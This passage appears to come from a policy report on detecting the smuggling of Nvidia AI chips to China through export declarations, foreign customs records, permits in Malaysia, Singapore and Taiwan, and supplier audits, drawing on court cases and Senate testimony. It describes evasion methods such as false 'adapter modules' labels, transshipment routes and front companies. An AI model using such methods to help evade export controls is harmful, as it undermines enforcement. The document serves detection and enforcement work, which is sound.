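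Without serial numbers, an analyst can add up declarations but cannot show that a server found in Shenzhen is one that left Los Angeles. To make that link, the analyst needs the manufacturer's sales records.

### How an analyst would search the data

The eCFR's *General Administrative Provisions* makes individual declarations confidential. Researchers outside government get published totals by tariff code and country, which aren't enough for the searches described here. BIS agents can query AES directly.

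An analyst would start with every line in 3A090 or 4A090, and every line whose description begins with ".z". For licensed goods, the analyst would then add up the shipments under each licence number and compare the total, consignee and destination with what BIS approved. For lines marked "no license required", the analyst would check why the goods did not need a licence. Since 19 November 2026, such a line for H100s going to Malaysia should mean that the buyer has its headquarters or ultimate parent in the United States, and BIS should be able to find the sale in the exporter's monthly report.

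This search finds only goods that the filer put in the right category, so the analyst also has to look at computers and computer parts filed with no control category. Leaving that field blank amounts to a legal claim that the goods do not require one. For goods that need no licence, BIS allows a blank field only if they are off the control list or controlled only for anti-terrorism reasons, and for China the exporter must give the category of anything on the list. An exporter can never properly leave the field blank for an H100.

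The remaining tests look for odd patterns among exporters and recipients.

| Test | What it catches | Honest trade it also flags |
|---|---|---|
| High price per unit or kilogram, with no control category | AI chips under a dull description | Network switches, laboratory instruments, expensive ordinary processors |
| Several exporters sending to one foreign address | One buyer behind many names | Warehouses and data centres with many tenants |
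| A company's first exports | Firms that someone set up or revived for smuggling | Start-ups, and established firms with a new tax number |
| Sudden growth | A small reseller that begins shipping servers by the hundred | A customer opening a data centre, or the release of a new chip |
| A freight forwarder as ultimate consignee | Goods that will probably move on | Clerical errors, and customers that use the forwarder's warehouse |
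| A business that does not match the goods | Front companies | Investment firms and family companies that buy on behalf of a data centre |

The last test needs company registers or websites, because the declaration does not include the exporter's line of business. It would have flagged Janford Realtor, a company in Tampa, Florida. Prosecutors say the company bought AI chips for China and had never completed a property deal, according to EconoTimes' *Five U.S. Cases Trace Alleged Routes for Nvidia Equipment to China*.

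Any one of these tests would give an enforcement office far more honest shipments to check than diverted ones. Suppose there are 50,000 legitimate shipments and 20 diverted ones in a year, and a test flags 2% of the legitimate shipments and 90% of the diverted ones. It would produce 1,000 false alarms and catch 18 real cases. Adding a second test with the same error rates would cut the false alarms to 20 and keep about 16 of the real cases, but only if honest companies that fail the first test are no more likely than others to fail the second. In practice, they are more likely to fail it. A new cloud company, for example, is likely to be a first-time exporter that grows fast and ships through a forwarder, all for legitimate reasons. If half of the 1,000 honest shipments also failed the second test, the office would still have 500 to clear.

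The most useful second check on an export declaration uses a different kind of evidence, such as payments. In the U.S. Department of Justice's *Two Chinese Nationals Arrested on Federal Complaint*, prosecutors allege that ALX Solutions, founded shortly after the licence requirement began, sent at least 21 shipments to shipping and forwarding companies in Singapore and Malaysia. An honest start-up might have done the same, but prosecutors also say that none of the companies named as recipients had paid ALX, while companies in Hong Kong and mainland China had, including one payment of $1 million. The export records made the company look unusual, and the bank records gave investigators a reason to think the named recipients were not the real customers.

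### Hao Global's "adapter modules" and "computer servers"

Alan Hao Hsu and his Texas company, Hao Global, pleaded guilty in October 2025 to smuggling and unlawful exports in the Operation Gatekeeper case, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *U.S. authorities shut down major China-linked AI tech smuggling network*. Over about eight months, they and others had exported or tried to export $160 million worth of H100 and H200 chips. CyberScoop puts the number of chips at more than 7,000, based on court documents.

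A check for newly registered companies would have missed Hao Global. Hsu founded it in 2014 and left it inactive until October 2024, when it began buying chips while based in a vacant office suite, according to Covering Katy News' *Fort Bend man pleads guilty to smuggling AI chips to China*. A check for first-time exporters would have worked better. In November 2024, Hsu inspected chips in North Carolina and sent shipping papers that described them as "Computer Servers". The chips went to Singapore and then to Hong Kong without a licence. Prosecutors estimate that about $50 million of Hao Global's chips reached China.

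*Prosecutors Map Nvidia's Smuggling Route to China* (Dennis, 2026) reports that the company also used the label "adapter modules". The label "computer servers" is roughly accurate, so a search for servers would find the shipment, but among many ordinary machines. The analyst would then need the price or the control category to pick it out. The same search would miss a shipment labelled "adapter modules".

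The government's fullest account of AES data in a chip case is in Fox's complaint against Benlin Yuan, the head of a Virginia IT company. The complaint contains allegations, not findings. It describes an unnamed Houston company that matches Hao Global, and it alleges that other exports in the scheme had the same kind of false description.

In May 2025, agents searched the Automated Export System (AES) for filings by a New York shipping company. Since 12 March it had declared "adapter groups", "adapter modules" and "adapter boards". All were marked "no license required", the control category was blank, and the final destination was listed as an air-freight facility near Toronto's airport. The filings named a Colorado company as the exporter. Agents visited its address and found a co-working space where nobody had heard of the company. They could find no valid bank account or business activity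 for it.

The filings therefore contained several warning signs. An airport cargo facility is not usually the final destination for adapters, and goods that are really staying in Canada usually need no declaration. But some of these filings had been in AES for two months. Fox describes the search after describing two visits to a New Jersey warehouse, where an undercover agent had watched workers cover Nvidia's labels with those of Sandkyan, an apparently invented brand. The search covered only one shipping company, which was already part of the investigation. Without a lead, investigators would have had to screen every high-value "adapter" leaving the country to find the same filings.

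Transport papers provided details missing from the declarations. Agents searched the shipping company's bills of lading for five days in March and found one for three pallets of "adapter groups", 23 pieces in all. The recipient was a logistics company in Hong Kong.

The complaint also describes a shipment whose paperwork changed before it could leave the country. Agents traced 85 A100s, worth about $663,000, from Yuan's office to a second New Jersey warehouse, where the packing slip named a company in Germany. After the agents visited, the freight forwarder changed, and new paperwork had the chips flying to Taiwan under another exporter's name. One document called them "contactors controller", an electrical switching part, and others called them "PCIE modules". BIS stopped the shipment.

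At that valuation each piece was worth $7,800, far more than an ordinary contactor. A price test would have flagged the shipment if the declared value was accurate. Someone who lies about the goods can also lie about the price, but the change of paperwork would be harder to hide. AES has codes for adding, changing, replacing and cancelling a filing, so an analyst could look for a cancelled shipment that reappears within days under a new exporter, with the same number of pieces and nearly the same weight. Honest exporters also correct their filings, but they rarely change the seller, the goods and the country all at once.

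### Earthmade's shipments to Malaysia

Prosecutors describe a different method in the case of Earthmade Computer, a reseller near Los Angeles. They accuse its owner, Greg Lui, of using false paperwork and shipments through other countries to smuggle servers to China (U.S. Department of Justice, *California Man Arrested for Smuggling More Than $300 Million*, 2026). Federal agents arrested Lui on 1 October 2026. He is charged with conspiracy to break the export laws, smuggling and conspiracy to launder money (Kovar, *Feds Arrest Solution Provider Owner In Alleged $300M GPU Server Smuggling Scheme*, 2026). Kovar sought comment from Lui and the company but reached a recorded message.

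The alleged shipments went through Malaysia and Singapore in 2023 and 2024. The papers listed buyers and destinations Earthmade could lawfully sell to, and neither destination required a licence at the time. In one transaction, Lui allegedly ordered 27 servers for about $7.6 million and had them shipped from Los Angeles to Kuala Lumpur. One of the alleged conspirators later told an official in Malaysia that the machines had gone on to a buyer based in China.

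Those servers cost about $281,000 each, a plausible price for an eight-chip H100 machine. If the filing gave the right category, quantity and value, an analyst could have estimated that 216 chips had gone to Malaysia, which would have been correct on the day they arrived.

The declaration could still have been false. If Lui knew that the servers were going on to China, as prosecutors allege, the rules required the declaration to name China as the country of ultimate destination. If an honest exporter sent the same 27 servers to the same address, and the Malaysian buyer secretly resold them a month later, that exporter's declaration would be true, even though every field in it could be identical. AES data cannot separate the two cases because the difference lies in what the exporter knew. Investigators need messages, payments or a witness to show this knowledge. A false description such as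 "adapter modules" is easier to detect because it may not match the goods' price and weight, and someone can open the box.

AES data could still have helped an analyst identify Earthmade as a company worth investigating. According to the indictment, Earthmade received more than $176 million from two Malaysian shipping companies between January and October 2024. At $281,000 a server, that would pay for more than 600 machines, which would need around 6 megawatts if they were H100 servers. An analyst who saw declarations on that scale could have asked where in Malaysia the machines were running. Shipping companies do not normally need hundreds of AI servers, although one might pay on behalf of a customer that does.

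Under the November 2026 rule, if an exporter declared "no license required" for a new shipment to Kuala Lumpur, investigators would have reason to check that the buyer had its headquarters or parent company in the United States. For any other buyer, the exporter would have to name an end user to BIS before shipping. Investigators could then check that claim, though a false end user could still get through.

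### Sales inside the United States

No one files an export declaration when Nvidia sells chips to a customer in California, even if the customer belongs to a foreign company. CBS News' *2 California companies are buying Nvidia's most advanced chips* (2026) identified two such customers with Chinese owners, RiCloud AI and Aivres. The US government has not accused either of wrongdoing, according to AIAIAI.FYI's *CBS News finds Nvidia sells top AI chips* (2026).

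RiCloud AI runs data centres from San Jose and is on Nvidia's list of preferred partners. According to Faisal (2026), in *CBS Investigation*, Nvidia treats RiCloud's purchases as domestic sales in its public filings, while CBS traced the company's ownership to a Chinese parent, Yuxing InfoTech. Both can be right, because a company that buys chips in the United States can have a foreign owner. A count by location would put the chips in the United States until an export record showed otherwise, while a count by owner would assign them to the Chinese parent from the start.

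CBS also found that some chips had later been leased or sold to companies in Southeast Asia. If the hardware left the country, someone should have filed a declaration, and BIS can search for the California companies as exporters. If the chips stayed in California and the customer used them over a network, BIS would find no declaration, because the filing requirement does not cover electronic exports.

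Records of domestic sales can also help detect smuggling. Hao Global bought its chips from an American supplier, which had an invoice and Hsu's signed acknowledgement that the chips could not leave the country without a licence. AES would contain a record only once someone declared the chips at the border, possibly as "adapter modules". BIS could find missing chips by comparing the supplier's sales with what is in the buyer's data centres, but this depends on how well sellers screen their customers.

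### Shipments that never touch the United States

The largest gap is in shipments between foreign countries. When a server maker in Taiwan sends H100 servers straight to Johor, US export controls apply, but the sender files nothing in AES. BIS tells reexporters and firms exporting from abroad that they may skip the steps on export declarations. The form would not work for them anyway, because it requires a US port of export, a US state of origin and a filer in the United States.

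Exports to Malaysia recorded in the Automated Export System (AES) can fall while the number of chips arriving there rises. If an American server maker moves assembly from California to Taiwan, its Malaysian customers may receive the same machines, but those machines will no longer appear in US declarations. An analyst who compared only US figures might wrongly conclude that the export controls had reduced the flow of chips to Malaysia.

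AES may also record only the first part of a shipment's journey. In the Super Micro case, prosecutors allege that three people arranged for servers built in the United States to go through Taiwan to a company in Southeast Asia, and that some then went to China. EconoTimes reports that one defendant, Wally Liaw, has pleaded not guilty, that another, Willy Sun, has pleaded guilty, and that neither Super Micro nor Nvidia is a defendant. According to Dennis, prosecutors put sales to the Southeast Asian company at $2.5 billion and the value of servers forwarded to China at $510 million. US declarations would cover the flight to Taiwan but not the later flights, so an AES count would not show that the servers had moved on.

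The licence applications and monthly reports that BIS now requires for Malaysia and four other countries fill part of this gap, but honest filings reveal little about chips moved in secret. BIS needs the Taiwanese export record and the Malaysian import record to see whether the servers left Taiwan and reached Johor.

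## Using foreign customs records and transit permits

Matt Borman, a former senior BIS official, thinks the agency's next big step would be to learn what leaves third countries and where it goes, according to Export Compliance Daily's *Former Official*. He said the last such step came in George W. Bush's second term, when BIS got good data on what was leaving the United States under its licences. That data matters because, he said, exporters use only about half of approved licences.

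### Three kinds of foreign record

Published trade totals are the easiest customs data to get, because anyone can download them. Most governments release them monthly for each tariff code and trading partner, with the value, the weight and often the number of units. A jump in Malaysia's computer imports appears within a month or two. The totals contain no company names, so a regulator learns which country and month to look at, but not which buyer.

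A shipment-level record covers one consignment and names the importer, the foreign seller, the goods and their value. Customs services usually keep these records confidential, so another government has to ask for them, often under a customs mutual assistance agreement, in which two services promise to help with each other's investigations.

Data companies sell shipment records from some countries, including India. In October 2024 Bloomberg used such records to trace about 1,100 Dell servers that an Indian drug company had sent to Russia. The servers, a model built for high-end AI chips, were worth about $300 million. Many had come from Malaysia, so Indian import records also gave some information about Malaysian exports. A regulator can buy this data without alerting anyone or waiting for a reply, but only where local law allows its release. Singapore, Malaysia and Taiwan do not routinely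 release theirs. The United States publishes cargo manifests for ships, but these are little help because most AI servers travel by air.

The third kind is the permit for strategic goods, which are goods with possible military uses. Governments usually ask who will receive the goods and why before issuing one. These permits contain the best information on the end user, but they cover only exporters who apply.

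### Tariff codes for AI equipment

Customs services classify goods with the Harmonized System, a list of codes whose first six digits are the same in nearly all trading countries. AI equipment can fall under several of these codes.

| Code | What it covers | AI equipment likely to be there | What else is there |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8471.50 | Processing units that are not part of a complete computer system | AI servers | Ordinary servers, desktop computers without a screen |
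| 8471.49 | Computers presented as whole systems | Some complete racks | Office and laboratory systems |
| 8471.80 | Other computer units | Some plug-in AI cards | Ordinary graphics cards, control units |
| 8473.30 | Computer parts and accessories | Boards that carry several AI chips | Motherboards, memory modules, cases |
| 8542.31 | Processors and controllers in chip form | AI chips before assembly | Chips for phones, cars and laptops |

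These codes classify a product by its function in a computer system, not its speed. Customs services have also had little financial reason to separate AI servers from other computers. Under a trade agreement from the 1990s, most large trading countries charge no duty on computers, their parts or chips, so they lose no revenue from a wrong code.

Customs records can list the same chip under several codes. It might leave a packaging plant in Taiwan under 8542.31, return from a board factory abroad under 8473.30 and leave again inside a server under 8471.50. An analyst who adds up the shipments under all three codes counts the chip three times.

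Countries can add their own digits to the six-digit international codes. The eight-digit list shared by Southeast Asian countries separates processing units for personal computers from all others, which excludes desktop machines but still groups ordinary servers with AI servers. In January 2026, the United States put a 25% tariff on imports of a few AI chips, including the H200, and defined them by TPP and memory bandwidth, so customs officers can evidently work with a code based on performance. But the US code covers only a narrow band of chips entering the United States, so it would not identify a B300 server flown from Taiwan to Malaysia. The next edition of the international list takes effect in January 2028, and until then any narrower code has to be national.

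### Mirror comparison

Taiwan's reported exports to Malaysia should roughly equal Malaysia's reported imports from Taiwan. Statisticians call checking one figure against the other a mirror comparison.

In an invented example, Taiwan reports $520 million of exports to Malaysia under 8471.50 in March, while Malaysia reports $430 million of imports from Taiwan. Import values usually include freight and insurance, which export values usually leave out. If those costs add 2%, Malaysia should have reported about $530 million, so the gap to explain is about $100 million rather than $90 million.

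| Innocent cause | How it creates a mismatch | What to check |
|---|---|---|
| Timing | Servers leave on 30 March and clear Malaysian customs in April | Totals for several months |
| Valuation | A Singaporean trader buys at one price and resells at a higher one, and each customs service sees a different invoice | Weights and unit counts |
| Free zones | Servers sit in an area that customs law treats as outside the country, and the import figures may omit them | The zone operator's records |
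| Transit | Servers only change planes in Malaysia, but the Taiwanese exporter declared it as the destination | Air waybills |
| Origin | Malaysia attributes a server to the country that made it, even if it arrived from Taiwan | Malaysian imports from the United States and other server-making countries |
| Classification | The exporter uses 8471.50 and the importer 8471.80 | The related codes added together |

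Suppose timing explains $40 million of the gap, free zones $20 million and classification $15 million. The remaining $25 million would buy 60 to 100 AI servers at the prices discussed below. That is a reason to ask both customs services for the declarations, but weak evidence of smuggling, because any of the adjustments could be off by $25 million.

A close match between the exporting and importing countries' figures is weak evidence too. If a smuggler declares Malaysia as the destination but flies the servers to Hong Kong, Taiwan records an export that Malaysia never records as an import, and comparing the two countries' figures can expose the diversion. But if the servers land in Malaysia and leave for China a month later, the figures agree, and the analyst has to look at Malaysia's exports under the same customs codes, especially to Hong Kong and to countries with few data centres. Malaysia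 also assembles and exports computers of its own, so the AI servers could be a small part of a large legitimate total, and a smuggler can file them under another code. China's import figures would help only if someone declared the servers on arrival.

Company accounts are a poor substitute for either side of the comparison. *Man handed 41 charges in relation to Nvidia chips case* (Tan, 2026) reports that Nvidia attributed 22% of one quarter's billings to Singapore, which made the country look like its largest market after the United States. A Singaporean minister told parliament in February 2025 that products physically delivered there made up less than 1% of Nvidia's revenue. The rest of the billings were for goods that went elsewhere. Comparing Nvidia's accounts with Singapore's import figures would therefore have made billions of dollars' worth of chips appear to be missing, although they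 were never due to arrive there.

### Converting value into chips

Trade totals are in dollars, so an analyst needs a price to turn them into chips. Suppose Malaysia imports $100 million of servers, all of them eight-chip AI machines costing $250,000 to $400,000 each:

$100 million ÷ $400,000 = 250 servers, or 2,000 chips

$100 million ÷ $250,000 = 400 servers, or 3,200 chips

The price range is reasonable for H100 servers. Those in the Earthmade case cost about $281,000 each, and the Dell servers that went to Russia averaged about $270,000. The range is probably too low for newer machines, since eight-chip B200 servers have often sold for around half a million dollars.

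| If the whole $100 million went on | Servers | Chips | Total TPP |
|---|---|---|---|
| H100 servers at $400,000 | 250 | 2,000 | 31.7 million |
| H100 servers at $281,000 | 356 | 2,848 | 45.1 million |
| H100 servers at $250,000 | 400 | 3,200 | 50.7 million |
| B200 servers at $500,000 | 200 | 1,600 | 57.6 million |

The B200 order has the fewest chips but the most computing power. A regulator who does not know the chip model can therefore misjudge which of two shipments has more computing power.

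The assumption that every server is an AI server matters even more. If the statistics include the number of units, the analyst can relax it. Say the $100 million covers 2,000 units, and ordinary servers average $10,000. With *x* AI servers at $281,000 each:

281,000*x* + 10,000(2,000 − *x*) = 100,000,000

This gives *x* ≈ 295, or about 2,360 chips, instead of 2,848. Pricing the AI servers at $400,000 or $250,000 each gives about 1,640 or 2,670 chips, respectively. The method depends on the average price of an ordinary server, which varies a lot, and on both countries counting units in the same way. If customs officers enter a 72-chip rack as one unit, the estimate will be badly wrong.

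The declared price may also include networking equipment, support contracts or a reseller's margin, and a smuggler can understate it. Even an accurate estimate leaves the owner, the user and the address unknown.

### Permits in Malaysia, Singapore and Taiwan

On 14 July 2025, Malaysia began requiring a strategic trade permit for all exports, transhipments and transits of high-performance AI chips of US origin, as the trade ministry (MITI) announced in *Export, Transshipment and Transit of High-Performance AI Chips of US Origin* (2025). The ministry relied on section 12 of the Strategic Trade Act 2010, a "catch-all" provision for goods not on Malaysia's list of strategic items. The section requires a company to notify the authorities at least 30 days before moving such goods if it knows or reasonably suspects that someone will misuse them. The Star's *Miti imposes permit requirement on US-origin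 AI chip exports* (2025) quotes the ministry as calling the measure a way to close gaps while it considered adding the chips to the list.

The legal basis for Malaysia's directive is narrower than the announcement suggests. According to Baker McKenzie's *Malaysia introduces new export control directive for advanced AI chips*, section 12 covers unlisted goods that may contribute to weapons of mass destruction. Rahmat Lim's *Malaysia implements export control measures on advanced AI chips* (2025) describes the directive's purpose in similar terms. An exporter sending servers to a Chinese shopping company could argue that it does not suspect they will contribute to such weapons. It could also argue that the chips are not of "US origin", because customs services usually assign origin by place of manufacture and factories in Taiwan make most of Nvidia's chips. Adding the chips to the strategic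 items list based on their performance would remove both arguments.

Malaysian officials can count the AI chips that leave with a permit, but they have no matching list of those that arrived. The country requires no licence to import the chips, and data centres need not disclose their end users (Teoh, 2026, *Malaysia says it is working with S'pore, US to curb chip smuggling*). Officials could still search export declarations for expensive servers with no permit attached, which should now be rare.

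Singapore's rules put more weight on honest declarations. Its Strategic Goods (Control) Act requires permits for strategic goods, but its control list follows those agreed by groups of supplier countries, which don't include the AI chip categories that the United States added on its own. A server might still need a permit for another reason, such as its encryption functions. The Ministry of Home Affairs' *Investigating breaches of other countries' export controls* (2026), a parliamentary reply, confirms that Singapore enforces only its own laws. Companies there can still be prosecuted for lying about a shipment. When police announced the first charges over AI servers, Singapore Customs was also looking for offences under the Customs Act and the Regulation of Imports and Exports Act, according to the Singapore Police Force's *Three men to be charged for fraud by false representation* (2025).

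Taiwan has a permit system for "strategic high-tech commodities" under its Foreign Trade Act, which takes the destination and end user into account. Because so many AI servers are first shipped from Taiwan, BIS could learn of a diversion earlier from Taiwanese permits than from anything filed in Malaysia or Singapore, provided the exporter names the true buyer.

### The Keelung case

On 24 August 2026, prosecutors in Keelung, a port city near Taipei, indicted a group that included an Nvidia manager and two former Super Micro employees. EconoTimes and ABC News' *Taiwan charges 9 over AI server exports to China* (2026), an Associated Press report, report nine defendants, while the headline of Focus Taiwan's *8 indicted over illegal Nvidia server exports to China* (2026) gives eight.

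The prosecutors allege that the group obtained 130 servers with B300 chips and got 74 of them into China. At eight chips per server, the usual number, that would be 592 chips. The other 56 servers never left Taiwan. The alleged routes would have left different traces in customs data:

| Alleged route | Servers | Where customs data could help |
|---|---|---|
| Taiwan to Indonesia to China | 50 | Taiwanese and Indonesian figures should match on the first leg, so the evidence is in Indonesia's exports |
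| Taiwan directly to China | 16 | Taiwan's own export declarations, if the description, price or weight looks wrong |
| Taiwan to Japan to Hong Kong to mainland China | 8 | Japanese export and Hong Kong import records |

Even at half a million dollars each, the 50 servers sent through Indonesia would be worth only $25 million. Nobody is likely to notice that amount in national trade totals, especially if it is spread over several months. BIS has since required licences for five countries, including Indonesia but not Japan.

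Prosecutors say some defendants set up a company in Japan and some created fake websites and falsified information. They also say the sales rules required staff to visit any client buying more than eight high-end servers. The Japanese route carried exactly eight servers, though this could be a coincidence.

The prosecutors describe the Nvidia manager, whom they identify only as Chang, as the "key figure" who authorised the release of the chips. They want the maximum five-year sentence for Chang and three others. Nvidia said it would work with the Taiwanese authorities to resolve the allegations. Super Micro said the arrests of its two former employees resulted from its cooperation with the authorities. If so, company information was important to the case, but it is unclear whether the company, a customs officer or an informant first raised suspicions.

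### The 917 servers in Singapore

In November 2026, Singapore charged Shi Bingzhe with 41 offences over 917 servers that allegedly contained Nvidia chips. Shi was a director of Superphi and chief operating officer of NJ Global Financial. According to AsiaOne's *Nvidia chips fraud* (2026), the two companies purportedly acquired the servers from Aperia International, a Singaporean firm, in 41 transactions. Police say Shi had reasonable grounds to believe that the servers were the proceeds of fraud by Aperia.

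The alleged fraud consisted of misleading suppliers about who would use the servers. The Singapore Police Force's *Four Individuals Face Additional Charges And Four Companies Face Charges* (2026) alleges that three Aperia executives told Dell, Super Micro and Asus, between November 2023 and February 2025, that an Aperia company would use the servers itself. Police accuse a fourth man, Li Ming, of telling Super Micro that his company, Luxuriate Your Life, would hold its servers and lease them out. No court has yet ruled on the charges.

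If each of the 917 servers held eight chips, there would be 7,336 chips, more than ten times as many as allegedly reached China in the Keelung case. But the charges against Shi concern how the companies acquired the servers, and do not establish that any reached China. *Nvidia chips case* (Chua, 2026) reports early findings in the wider investigation that Dell and Super Micro servers went to Singaporean companies and then to Malaysia. A customs declaration naming Malaysia could therefore have been accurate even if the statement to the supplier was false.

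An anonymous tip started the Singaporean investigation. Singapore's home affairs minister said in March 2025 that the tip had not come from any country, and the ministry has since repeated that it acted independently. Tan, however, links the case to an American inquiry into the Chinese AI company DeepSeek, and that inquiry did draw attention to Singapore.

### What governments share

Singaporean police needed foreign records to check the companies' declarations. Fortune's *Singapore probes potential fraud in Nvidia AI chip shipments* (2025) reported that Singapore had asked Malaysia and the United States for information on where the servers finally went. More than a year and a half later, the Ministry of Home Affairs' *Singapore's Investigations into Alice Huang (Huang Le) and Megaspeed International Pte Ltd* (2026) reported that help had been limited. It said that Super Micro had not cooperated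 fully and that police and prosecutors had raised this with US authorities in July 2025. Police had repeated the request to the Justice Department and the FBI several times since September 2025.

When The Straits Times asked US agencies for an explanation, the FBI did not respond, the State Department had nothing to add, and the Justice Department pointed to its March press statement on the Super Micro arrests, according to Garekar (2026), in *Singapore, US commit to continue discussions on Megaspeed case*. This may be partly because prosecutors often hold back evidence before a trial. Singapore told its parliament in April 2026 that the United States had not approached it with information about any Singaporean involvement in the Super Micro case.

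Accounts of Malaysia's role differ. Teoh reports that Malaysia's prime minister, Anwar Ibrahim, said in November 2026 that his country had received no formal request from Singapore or the United States. He was answering questions about Megaspeed, a Singaporean cloud company under investigation, so the two accounts may refer to different requests. An informal call between police forces also might not count as a formal request. By then, Malaysia's trade ministry was working with customs to find out whether anyone had re-exported chips imported by Megaspeed or its Malaysian affiliate, according to AsiaOne's *MITI says it never cleared Megaspeed, Speedmatrix* (2026). Many of the servers in the Singaporean investigations had left for Malaysia at least 20 months earlier.

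Differences in law make sharing harder. A Singaporean officer cannot open a case merely because someone shipped a server in violation of an American licensing rule, but can investigate a lie to a supplier or a false customs declaration. An American request is more likely to succeed if it identifies the suspected lie and includes an air waybill number, a date and a recipient, which let a customs officer find a single declaration. BIS may be reluctant to send that much detail because it can expose a company's customers or an informant.

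On 1 December 2026, CNA's *Malaysia asks US for names of firms importing advanced Nvidia chips* (2026) reported that Malaysia's trade minister, Johari Abdul Ghani, had asked the United States who was importing the chips into Malaysia. He said Malaysian authorities lacked proper records of chip customers and were struggling to enforce the new rules. The News International's *Malaysia asks US for Nvidia AI chip importers list* (2026) reported that he made the request in parliament.

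Every Malaysian import declaration names an importer, but customs officers searching under tariff code 8471.50 see AI servers mixed with thousands of ordinary machines. With a list of company names from BIS or Nvidia, they could find the right declarations and then check whether the same companies had exported anything. BIS's new licence applications and monthly reports should contain many of those names for shipments after 19 November 2026. For older shipments, Malaysia would need the sales records of Nvidia, its server makers and their distributors.

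## Auditing distributors, server makers and their customers

Company sales records contain the importers' names that Malaysia asked for, but no single company has them all. Nvidia's records often don't go beyond the server maker, and a reseller further down the supply chain may be the only company with the delivery address. A partner audit combines these records and checks them against the equipment.

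When the US Commerce Department asked Nvidia in late 2024 how its chips were reaching China, Nvidia had to ask Super Micro and Dell to check that customers in Southeast Asia still had the servers they had bought, Fortune reported. According to Wccftech, Nvidia was particularly worried that users in China had forged serial numbers.

Nvidia gets some information directly from customers, for example when they send in a chip for repair, and it also visits them after delivery. On 30 November 2026, it announced that it would continue these "post-shipment verifications" alongside a location tool called Fleet Intelligence. A regulator assessing the visits would need to know how many sites Nvidia checks, who chooses the machines to inspect and how often a check fails.

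### What Nvidia's chief executive told the Senate

Jensen Huang's testimony to the Senate Banking Committee on 3 December 2026 was mostly about what Nvidia had believed. In *Statement of Jensen Huang*, Huang (2026) said he believed Nvidia had not sold restricted chips to any customer it thought was diverting them to China or would do so. He said he had not believed that Megaspeed, the Singaporean cloud company under investigation, was diverting chips, and that no company could stop smuggling alone. *Jensen Huang hearing* (Mollman and Feldman, 2026) reports that he accepted under questioning that computers containing Nvidia chips were being smuggled into China.

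Huang's assurance could be accurate even if thousands of chips reached China, because Nvidia often has no dealings with the company that installs them. But ignorance is only a partial defence, because BIS tells exporters that they may not "self-blind" by avoiding information that would mean they needed a licence.

Senator Ruben Gallego pressed Jensen Huang on Megaspeed's ownership, saying that Nvidia had at some point put the company on Nvidia's own no-sell list. Huang replied that ownership was not the reason, and that he remembered Megaspeed as a Singaporean company with a Singaporean owner (transcript in *An Edit of Jensen Huang Testimony U.S. Senate Committee on Banking*, Decoding Fox News, 2026). An auditor would want to know when and why Nvidia listed Megaspeed, and everything Megaspeed received afterwards through other sellers.

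Senators from both parties were hostile. The chairman, Tim Scott, asked whether such companies could be trusted with sensitive technology "without perpetual oversight", and Elizabeth Warren accused Huang of lying to justify his sales to China (Hendrix 2026, *Transcript of Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Testimony Before the Senate Banking Committee*). Pete Ricketts questioned Huang's credibility and wanted to subpoena Nvidia's board. US officials had also reportedly pointed to gaps in Nvidia's checks on its customers (Dent 2026, *NVIDIA's smuggling problem is getting worse*).

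*‘Troubling and potentially telling’* (Gioino, 2026) reports that a Republican senator has demanded the Commerce Department letters that would show what the government had told Nvidia. These could settle part of the argument. If officials warned Nvidia about a customer and the sales continued, Huang's account would be much harder to accept. The committee has authorised a subpoena for the Commerce Secretary, Howard Lutnick, in case he does not appear voluntarily on 17 December.

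Nvidia told investors on 4 December that it was also re-evaluating certain shipments of controlled products in Taiwan, according to Second Order by TKN (2026), in *Prosecutors allege $2.5 billion of servers. The loss is unbooked*. The day before, it had withdrawn its earlier conclusion that its internal controls were sound as of January 2026. It said the weaknesses in those controls had not caused errors in its published accounts.

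### Identifying the buyer and its owners

The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Industry Guidance to Prevent Diversion of Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (May 2025) is the closest thing to an official audit checklist. It lists 11 warning signs and seven steps, mainly for checking new customers and companies that rent out computing power.

The auditor starts with the buyer's name, address, website and line of business, and asks a new customer for its business licence. The buyer should also state where its ultimate parent is headquartered and whether it will use, stock, resell or rent out the servers. If it plans to resell them, the auditor needs the next buyer's name and address.

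Those answers then have to match company registers, websites and the restricted-party lists. BIS's warning signs at this stage include:

- a customer that received no advanced chips before October 2022, or has received far more since
- a home address for an order too big for personal use
- little online presence, or suspicious differences between the English website and the version in another language
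- an address that belongs to a law firm, virtual office or shipping company, or that is close to a company on a restricted list
- a refusal to say where the parent company is based

The October 2022 warning sign applies to much of the AI cloud industry, which grew up after that date. Huang told senators that he first met Alice Huang, then a Megaspeed executive, at a dinner for new cloud customers in late 2023, and that almost all the executives there worked for young companies. A seller that turned away every young company would lose many legitimate customers, so it is more sensible to examine a young company's finances and premises more closely.

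Janford Realtor, the Tampa company, should have failed a seller's screening on its name alone, which suggests a real estate business. Dennis reports that two people, Hon Ning Ho and Cham Li, ran it and collected $3.89 million in wire transfers from China. According to prosecutors, the group exported 400 A100 chips through Malaysia and Thailand, and agents stopped a further 50 H200s. In eight-chip servers, 400 A100s would need roughly 300 kilowatts, more than any estate agent's office has. A seller could have asked where the chips would run and who was paying for them. BIS's advice covers domestic customers too, so a Florida address was no reason to skip these questions. Screening doesn't work, however, if the seller is part of the scheme.

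### Testing the site

Next, the auditor checks whether the buyer could run the servers it has ordered. BIS recommends getting a written statement from the data centre that the buyer is allowed to operate there and that the site has the infrastructure for the servers. BIS considers it a warning sign if the data centre cannot confirm its power, cooling or space.

An eight-chip H100 server needs about 10 kilowatts. The 2,000 H100s already in Johor fill 250 servers, which use about 2.5 megawatts. The order for another 125 servers would add 1.25 megawatts. If the site's electricity contract is for 3 megawatts, the buyer has to explain where the rest of the power will come from or where the extra servers will go.

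The evidence is better if it comes from someone other than the buyer. The auditor can ask the landlord to confirm the lease and the power company to confirm the supply. BIS also recommends, but does not require, that suppliers visit the data centre or send an independent certified auditor.

BIS believes data centres with the infrastructure to run at least 10 megawatts of advanced servers merit extra scrutiny, because they could give Chinese companies access to enough chips to train AI models. Ten megawatts can run about 1,000 H100 servers, or 8,000 chips. The same amount of electricity would provide about 60% more computing power with B200 servers, which use about 14 kilowatts each.

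The 10-megawatt threshold now looks high, because the November 2026 remote-access rule starts at about 758 H100s, which need only about 1 megawatt. A seller that examined only sites above 10 megawatts would miss many that matter under the newer rule.

### Matching invoices to installed machines

Before visiting a customer, the auditor should use the seller's invoices and the factory's records to list the servers that should be there, because a customer that has lost or sold some servers can leave them off its own list. For each server, the auditor needs the serial numbers of the machine and its eight chips, since someone could remove the chips and leave the case in its rack.

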